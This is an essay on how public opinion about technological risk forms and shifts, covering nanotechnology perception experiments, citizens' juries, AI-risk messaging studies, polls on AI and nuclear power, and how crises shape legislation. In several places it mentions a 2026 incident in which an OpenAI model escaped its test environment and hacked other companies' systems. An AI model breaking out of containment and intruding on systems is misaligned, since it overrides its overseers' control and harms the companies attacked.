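Researchers have tested the items at the top of this list far more than those at the bottom. They also can't easily show that anyone's judgement improved, because they would need a right answer to compare it with. Nobody knew in 2006 how harmful nanoparticles were, and nobody knows now how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

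### Who had heard of nanotechnology

In December 2006, almost seven years after President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, most Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, asked about 1,500 people how much they had heard of it, and 53% said "nothing at all", 28% "just a little", 13% "some" and 5% "a lot". Yet after reading a two-sentence definition, only 11% were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

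Among people who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Earlier polls had found the same pattern, and some commentators concluded that support would grow as awareness spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the published version of the study, calls this idea the "familiarity hypothesis".

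However, people who knew about nanotechnology in 2006 also worried less than others about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, and reading about nanotechnology cannot have reassured them about those risks. They were more likely to be white, male and well educated, and to have an individualistic outlook, meaning they disliked restrictions on private choice and business. Braman and colleagues concluded that this outlook led people both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it.

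### What balanced information did

The researchers gave about 350 other people two more paragraphs. One described benefits, such as stronger materials and new medical treatments. The other described possible risks, such as harm from inhaling some nanomaterials and loss of privacy from invisible monitoring devices. Neither mentioned the self-replicating machines that had started the debate. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit relative to risk.

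The average hardly differed between the two groups, but people with different values had moved in opposite directions. The study sorted people by their answers to a questionnaire on whether they put individual freedom or the community first, and whether they preferred a hierarchical or an equal society.

| Outlook | Average score, definition only | Average score, definition and balanced paragraphs |
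| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Among people who did not read the paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were slightly more negative about nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians, but among those who did, they were clearly more positive. The gap shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range, which is modest but striking for two short paragraphs. Contrary to the familiarity hypothesis, people who had known little about nanotechnology did not become more favourable on average.

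The researchers attribute this to "cultural cognition", the tendency to believe that conduct one admires is also safe. Someone who admires business finds it easier to think that its products are harmless. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. One attributed the arguments to fictional experts, and *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues) gives its sample as about 1,600 adults. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When they saw experts like themselves on both sides, the groups' views moved closer together.

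The other experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people read about. Reading that it could protect them from arsenic in groundwater or from biological weapons made people think nanotechnology was more dangerous. Their anxiety about the threat apparently extended to the technology that protects against it, so listing a technology's protective uses may not reassure the public.

Kahan and Rejeski feared that nanotechnology would become as divisive as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but it never became a political fight on that scale. Probably no party or large campaign gave people a reason to stay divided as they had been in the experiment. AI has much more prominent advocates and opponents, so the experiment may predict public reaction to AI better than it predicted the reaction to nanotechnology.

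### The deficit model

Scholars use the term "deficit model" for the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining the science will make them trust it. The nanotechnology experiment is evidence against this belief, since the same explanation shifted people's views in opposite directions.

Another argument is that people often object to a technology for reasons that a science lesson does not cover. *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) traces the official change of mind in Britain to two disputes of the 1990s. The government began the decade by assuring people that British beef carried no risk from mad cow disease, and had to admit in 1996 that the disease had probably spread to humans. Genetically modified soya arrived the same year, and the argument over it was partly about who would profit and whether anyone could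 trust the regulators, which more facts about genes would not have settled. By 2004 the government had rejected "simplistic notions of the public being ignorant of science" in its science strategy.

The criticism can go too far. People did lack basic facts about nanotechnology, and some liked it more after learning them, though that reaction isn't reliable.

### Upstream engagement and the NanoJury

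Critics of the deficit model proposed asking the public earlier and listening to the answers. Wilsdon and Willis made the founding case for this in *See Through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos. The approach is called "upstream engagement" because it happens before much research and development has taken place and before people have formed firm attitudes, according to *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics*. Participants therefore face the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, because they have to judge a technology before anyone knows its effects.

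Britain's first citizens' jury on nanotechnology, NanoJury UK, met in West Yorkshire in June and July 2005. Cambridge University's nanoscience centre, Greenpeace UK, the Guardian newspaper and a research centre at Newcastle University organised it. They recruited jurors through letters to people on the electoral register and through youth and community workers. Gavelin and colleagues report 16 jurors, while Singh, in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement*, reports 25 recruits.

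The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime, a subject they had chosen themselves. They then spent ten two-and-a-half-hour sessions on nanotechnology and questioned six witnesses. One was a campaigner who wanted a moratorium, according to Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, an account by a scientist who took part. In a speech reported by openDemocracy, Mohammed Alyas, a taxi driver on the jury, told the launch audience that "nano" had meant nothing to him at first, but that the jurors "unpacked a lot of it" by questioning witnesses.

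The jury made 20 recommendations, six of them unanimous:

- Manufacturers should test nanoparticles for safety as if they were new substances, and label them in plain English.
- Public money should go to long-term problems such as health and the environment.
- The government should be more open about where it spends research money.
- It should support nanotechnologies that bring jobs to Britain.
- Scientists should learn to communicate better.
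- A committee that includes members of the public should decide when to hold further juries.

None of these is a moratorium. The four jurors who presented the results in London that September said they were very positive about nanotechnology if it could be made safe. They had not become more negative as they learned more, according to the *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005). Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who evaluated the jury, called it a successful first step and thought it should reassure scientists and companies afraid of consulting the public.

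The official response was much less impressive. The chair of the government's coordinating group on nanotechnology promised to discuss the recommendations and report back, though he warned that such exercises would not determine policy alone. Gavelin and colleagues noted in 2007 that no reply had arrived, and Singh later complained that nobody had explained why. Participants at the launch had already noticed that no part of government considered itself responsible for the jury's broader questions, such as the direction of research spending. In Kingdon's terms, the jurors had put proposals into the policy stream but had no policy entrepreneur to promote them. European rules have required cosmetics makers to identify nanomaterials on their labels since 2013, but the jury was only one of many groups that had asked for labels.

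Singh also objects that the organisers chose the witnesses on nanotechnology, whereas the jurors had helped to choose those on crime. The scientists and officials then paid attention only to the half on nanotechnology, although the jurors' most urgent concerns were in the half on crime. Four years after the jury, *Public must be involved in nanotech policy debate* (2009) reported that a group of European academics still thought the governance of nanotechnology was limiting public debate.

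*A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* describes how 13 residents of east London began discussing a narrower question in January 2006: whether to use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They recommended waiting until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. Because the question was narrower and the Environment Agency was a partner, their advice went directly to a body with some responsibility for the subject.

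Individual scientists sometimes responded more directly than the government did. At another of these events, a woman asked whether she should put sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children. One of the scientists later told Gavelin and colleagues that nobody there could answer her and that her question had led to a grant proposal on how cells react to nanoparticles.

The exercises had mixed effects on opinion. In focus groups run by Demos and Lancaster University, concern rose as people learned about particular uses in food, cosmetics and warfare. Audiences at Small Talk, a series of public events, were more enthusiastic, but most people had come because they already liked science. The same selection problem misled readers of the American polls.

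### Experiments on AI risk

Most recent research on AI has tested short messages instead of long discussions. The largest set of experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none.

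The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

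In the second experiment, however, people who had read headlines about existential threats expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after correction and did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The evidence is fairly strong that reading such headlines doesn't make the public stop caring about present harms.

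Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes people's views of it. Such language made almost no difference among the 718 people who read neutral explanations with or without it. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophes. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. Their fear of humans losing control of AI did not clearly change, even though such warnings are largely about that risk.

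This study also provides some of the better evidence that people take in what they read. Of 900 participants, 815 answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. But they took the test right after each article, so it measures attention more than lasting knowledge.

A live event had a somewhat larger effect on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

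Estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. This increase does not show that their judgement improved, especially after so short a time on a question that divides specialists.

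The study has weaknesses. The audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Neither the Harvard survey nor the catastrophe reading had a control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. Braman and colleagues avoided this problem in 2006 by comparing separate groups, and Hoes and Gilardi later did the same.

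People who already know the arguments seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who read articles on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Changing someone's estimate of a risk is also different from getting them to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children's welfare motivated people most, and those about existential risk least. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, but the ranking fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

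### Months later, and in a crisis

All these experiments on the public measured opinion within minutes or hours of the message. Research on persuasion about other subjects suggests that much of the effect would soon have faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up in September 2026 with people who had earlier discussed an issue with an AI model or a human persuader. About 14% of the AI model's original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test on charitable giving, neither kind of persuader had a detectable influence on a new donation about four and a half months later.

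If the change in the Harvard audience's views faded as fast as the AI model's effect did, the average rise of six points would shrink to less than one. Sitting on a jury for 25 hours may well leave a deeper impression than a conversation or a lecture. Some participants in the British nanotechnology projects told Gavelin and colleagues that they still noticed the subject in newspapers and advertisements, but the interviews were voluntary and there was no control group.

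There is good evidence that a message can change people's views, in directions that depend partly on the audience. The evidence about what people learn is weaker. Research, mostly on other subjects, suggests that the change in views may not last long. None of these studies followed the same people through a real crisis, and studies of nanotechnology could not have done so because no nanotechnology crisis occurred.

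In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising future catastrophes. This advice is useful for a campaign after an incident, but it doesn't show whether earlier education made any difference. To learn that, researchers would have had to teach one group about AI risk before the incident, leave another group untaught, and question both again afterward.

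## How public opinion moves when a threat becomes visible

Without an experiment of that kind, most of the evidence on how people react to a real incident comes from opinion polls. News reports often confuse three things that polls measure:

- Direction is the side people take, such as whether they expect AI to do more harm than good.
- Salience is the weight they give the issue.
- Policy support is whether they back a particular measure, such as compulsory safety tests.

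The share of people who believe a threat is likely can differ widely from the share who consider it a top political issue. The online magazine The Argument polled about 3,000 American voters in late May and early June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Why attention fades

The American economist Anthony Downs described what usually happens to salience in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article in The Public Interest. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

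1. A problem exists and specialists worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they become eager to solve the problem quickly.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost them, in money or in changes to the way they live.
4. Some people get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over the news.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created in the second stage often survive.

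Downs predicted that public interest would fade even if nobody had solved the problem. He limited this prediction to problems that don't directly hurt most people, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. He expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most other problems, because people can see pollution and it affects nearly everyone.

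The cycle describes how much attention people pay to an issue, so it does not predict that they will switch between supporting and opposing it. Someone can stop thinking about nuclear reactors for years and still oppose them. Decades of polls on nuclear power show how long such a switch can last.

### What three nuclear accidents did to support

The figures in the first two rows below come from a question that CBS News and the New York Times repeated for decades. Those in the third row come from Gallup, the fourth from Ipsos MORI, and the last from WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling companies.

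| Accident | Country and measure | Before | After | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | United States, approve of building more nuclear plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986, after Chernobyl) |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | United States, same question | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) | 57% (2008) |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | United States, favour nuclear energy for electricity | 57% (days before the accident) | 57% (2012) | 44% (2016), 61% (2025) |
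| Fukushima | Britain, support new plants to replace old ones | 47% (late 2010) | 36% (June 2011) | 50% (December 2011) |
| Fukushima | Japan, favour nuclear energy | 62% (as people recalled it afterwards) | 39% (spring 2011) | No comparable figure |

The 23-point fall around Three Mile Island probably overstates the accident's effect. The earlier poll was almost two years old, and Harris polls show that opposition to new plants had been growing since 1975. Support did not return in the following years. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls in 1994 and found that most Americans already opposed new plants before Chernobyl.

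Chernobyl changed opinion more in Europe, where the fallout landed. In polls that Christopher Flavin of the Worldwatch Institute collected in 1987, under half of West Germans opposed new reactors before the accident and over four-fifths opposed them after it.

After Fukushima, British support for nuclear power recovered within nine months. In the United States, support fell to 43% on CBS's question in the days after the accident, but was unchanged on Gallup's question a year later. Support in Gallup's polling was lowest in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap, which is a likelier explanation for that fall than an accident five years earlier.

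Public support for nuclear power took much longer to recover in Japan. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper's polls did not find a majority in favour of restarting idle reactors until February 2023, when 51% supported it. Germany had no accident of its own, but it decided in 2011 to close its reactors, with the support of a little over half of the public. When the last three shut in April 2023, 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said the closure was wrong. In both countries the change followed a sharp rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

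Opinion recovered after an accident in most of these places, but the time it took ranged from months to decades, and fuel prices had a large influence. A recovery doesn't show that people forgot the danger, since they may have decided that the alternatives were worse.

### Checking whether a change is real

Two polls of the same public will seldom give exactly the same result, because each questions a different sample. Before explaining a change, one has to check that it is larger than chance would usually produce. For two separate random samples, the standard error of the difference is:

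standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each poll. Suppose concern rises from 45% to 50%, with 1,000 people in each poll. The standard error is √(0.0002475 + 0.00025), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the 5-point rise is about 2.2 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about once in 40 comparisons. Researchers usually treat a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

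Real polls are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters weight responses to match the population. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for a survey of 2,140 people, while the simple formula would give 2.1. If both polls in the example lost precision to the same degree, the rise from 45% to 50% would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which could reasonably be due to chance.

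Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. The September poll questioned 1,277 adults. If August's was about the same size, the rise was only 1.6 standard errors, and fewer after allowing for weighting. Concern may well have risen that month, but those two figures are weak evidence of it.

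### American opinion on AI from 2021 to 2026

Differences in question wording can shift poll results by more than any of these changes, so the best evidence comes from questions that pollsters repeat. The longest useful series on AI, from Pew Research Center (2026), began a year before ChatGPT. Pew asks people whether they are more excited than concerned about AI's growing role in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 version included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the answer choices were the same.

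Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. That share jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump coincided with both ChatGPT's spread and the first public warnings about extinction, and the survey data can't separate their effects.

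Other pollsters have shorter series. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether it does more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. YouGov (2025) has repeated questions about AI's effect on society and about human extinction.

| Question | Earlier readings | Most recent reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
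| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025) | 47% (June 2025) |

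Concern about extinction looks more like Downs's cycle. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov found that 46% of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". By the end of 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs, the figure was 36%. It then rose to 43% in June 2025, and no single event explains the increase.

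In each of these series, Americans are either warier than they were before ChatGPT or became warier again after 2024, but the series differ on the timing. This is partly because more than a third of Pew's respondents choose the middle answer, and people can grow more worried while still choosing it. Pew's average has also stayed stable because age groups moved in opposite directions. The share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

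### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Pollsters asked many more questions about AI in September, after an OpenAI model hacked into other companies' systems and leaders of AI companies called for slower development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

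YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a clear party divide over how serious AI's risks are. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

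| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether to slow or stop development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
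| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The 73% in the last row and YouGov's 43% from June 2025 come from questions too different to show whether fear of extinction rose. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about whether it will end the human race. YouGov also recruits its panel from people who sign up, whereas Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers for its March poll.

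In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) dealt with the wording problem by comparing five surveys. He included only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

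The five surveys, conducted between March and October 2026, come from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. The size of the gap depended heavily on whether the survey offered a middle answer. Only 9% were positive in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered one, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's March poll, which did not. Strong enthusiasm was rare. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

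Roser reads too much into Quinnipiac's 73% when he takes it as the share of people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. The question was about concern, and people can be very concerned about an outcome they think improbable because it would be so terrible. They can also say they are "somewhat concerned" without having thought about the probability. The Argument's figure of about a quarter is a better guide to how many voters consider extinction likely.

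### Did the July incident cause the rise?

Most of the measured rise in concern came before July 2026. The Quinnipiac figure rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, far more than chance would produce with samples of about 1,400. The rise Gallup measured was complete by May. That month YouGov (2026) found that most Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, so AP-NORC's similar result in September was not a new reaction to the incident.

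The best available comparison is between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, which used the same question before and after. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%. With about 1,400 people in each poll, and allowing for weighting, this is compatible with anything from a seven-point fall to a three-point rise, so a large jump is unlikely.

Subtracting the earlier trend doesn't isolate the incident's effect. The figure had been rising by about a point a month, and at that pace it would have reached 61% by September. The actual figure was lower, but that isn't evidence that a model breaking out of its test environment reassured people. The trend had probably already slowed, as it must eventually, because the people not yet worried are the hardest to worry.

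The question also fits the incident poorly, because people could find it alarming without expecting AI to harm them in daily life. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. The two Reuters/Ipsos polls can't show the incident's effect either, since both came after July. The rise between them, if real, coincided with the calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed.

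YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the incident had frightened people regardless of their politics, one would expect conservatives to have become more worried too. They may have, since overall concern fell in 2024 and concern among conservatives could have fallen then and later recovered, but two readings three years apart can't show whether that happened.

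The split resembles the one in the nanotechnology experiment, where reading the same two paragraphs moved people with different values in opposite directions. President Trump's resistance to slowing AI down may have signaled to Republicans and Democrats which position to take. Still, majorities in both parties said AI was developing too fast in AP-NORC's poll, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats.

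### Jobs, electricity bills and data centres

Ordinary worries about AI grew over the same period. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. When Pew asked about the next 20 years, the share rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In August 2025, Lange and Alper reported for Reuters that 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

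People are less worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, only a quarter were very worried about AI's effect on the jobs their families depended on, and another quarter were not worried at all. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, while views of AI's effect on society got worse. Fear of losing one's own job therefore can't explain the whole trend.

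Data centres made AI a local issue. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll described by Texas Scorecard (2026), 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use as reasons. Residents can object to a proposed data centre at a planning hearing, but they have no similar way to respond when a model escapes from a test.

The July incident probably added to an existing trend that had several causes. Its effect on opinion could be close to zero on broad questions and larger on narrow ones that nobody had asked before. A better estimate would require a pollster to interview the same people before and after an incident. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked some of its AI questions in both February–March and June–July, so another round in the autumn would have been useful.

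### How AI could matter so little and so much in the midterms

Worry about AI had little visible effect on how people chose candidates. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about, although half of them thought it was moving too fast. A new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll. The group had reason to prefer a higher ranking for AI, which makes the result more credible.

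After the election on 3 November, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also counts 41 local ballot contests over data centres, of which opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

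Both results can be true, and the simplest explanation is that they measure different things. Someone choosing a member of Congress has to fit the economy, health care, abortion and everything else into one vote, and when pollsters ask what drove that vote, people usually name their largest concern. A ballot measure covers one subject, so a voter who ranks data centres tenth can still vote against one without compromising on the other nine concerns.

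The voters were different too. The 1% comes from a poll about the election as a whole, while the ballot measures took place where somebody had proposed or feared a development. The 40 wins are good evidence about those places, but not about the country as a whole. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating them as a national mandate, because some areas want the investment.

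People can also oppose a data centre without wanting rules for frontier AI. Some of these voters were worried about water or their electricity bills, and might have voted the same way on an aluminium smelter. Others apparently connected the two. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings.

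Finally, voters can't easily use a candidate election to express a view on which the parties don't clearly differ, so an issue can matter to people in both parties and still move few votes between them. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the data-centre votes.

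### What legislators can infer

The direct electoral threat to legislators is small. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and AI is the deciding issue for 1% of them, or 3,000 people. If two-thirds of those support the same candidate, that candidate gains a lead of 1,000 votes, a third of a percentage point, which would change the result only in a very close race. Legislators therefore have little to fear from most voters whether they ignore AI or regulate it.

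Support for regulation is very broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought, by 73% to 23%, that developing AI safely was more important than keeping a lead over other countries. Both questions mention a cost, which many policy questions don't, but neither mentions that the rules might raise prices or delay a medical treatment. Downs's third stage begins when people notice costs like these. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults also think it highly important that the government promote technological innovation.

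Broad public support also doesn't determine which bill passes. Voters who want "safety standards" could accept a law that makes companies publish their own policies or one that lets an agency block a release. When most of the public isn't paying attention, those who follow the details, including companies with money to spend, have more influence over that choice. Leading the Future, a political network funded by Silicon Valley investors, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties.

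Some politicians reacted to public opinion before it could hurt them. As the election approached, the governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results don't show whether the change helped. Such politicians try to anticipate what the political scientist V. O. Key called "latent opinion", views that have little effect now but could matter a great deal once an event or an opponent activates them.

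Polls are poor at predicting when a threat will start to sway voters. In a discussion published by The Argument, its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court ended it.

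## What happened to prepared proposals in past crises

Public alarm gives legislators a reason to act, but they still need a bill. In many famous crises, somebody already had a proposal. The record of those proposals is mixed when one compares their contents before the crisis with what governments adopted, although people who recommend preparing early cite these cases as proof that it works.

### Which disasters changed the agenda

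Thomas Birkland's research on focusing events includes those that led to very little. *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland measured attention through news coverage and congressional hearings, and coded what witnesses testified about. He could then compare the agenda before and after an event, and check whether deaths and damage explained the change. This method measures what Congress discussed, which can change a great deal without any new law.

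Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Parts of the solution already existed. In 1986, for example, Congress had created a fund to pay for spill cleanup but had never authorised anyone to spend the money. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Birkland points out that its effects were intangible and that the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

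Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues on the agenda, and that interest groups often tried to expand or contain an issue afterwards. How a field had organised beforehand made a difference. Seismologists and engineers already had a programme for safer building, so hearings after earthquakes often dealt with preventing damage. Hearings after hurricanes, which had no comparable group of experts, dealt mostly with relief money. Organisation can also produce stalemate, as in nuclear power, where both supporters and opponents were well organised.

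### The drug law of 1938

Under a 1906 law, an American company could sell a lethal medicine as long as the medicine met its own stated strength and its label was not false. In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, assembled a group to write a replacement, mostly government lawyers and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials, with three outside advisers. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June. He later admitted that he had not read all of it, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by David Cavers, a law professor who was one of the outside advisers.

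The drafters had met drug and food companies in April without showing them any text. Cavers came to think this was a mistake, because it aroused a suspicion that never went away. For the next five years Copeland introduced one revised bill after another while different opponents attacked different parts:

- Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once.
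- Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on lead and arsenic residues.
- The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control of advertising.

The law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence Congress, so the agency put together an exhibit of products it had little or no power to remove from sale. FDA's *Part II* lists a worthless diabetes cure, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and an eyelash dye that permanently blinded at least one woman.

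In autumn 1937 the Tennessee company Massengill began selling a liquid form of the new drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the company had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The FDA puts the deaths at 107, many of them children. Inspectors tracked down almost all of the 240 gallons distributed, but their only legal ground for seizing the product was that the company had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions in alcohol, when it contained no alcohol.

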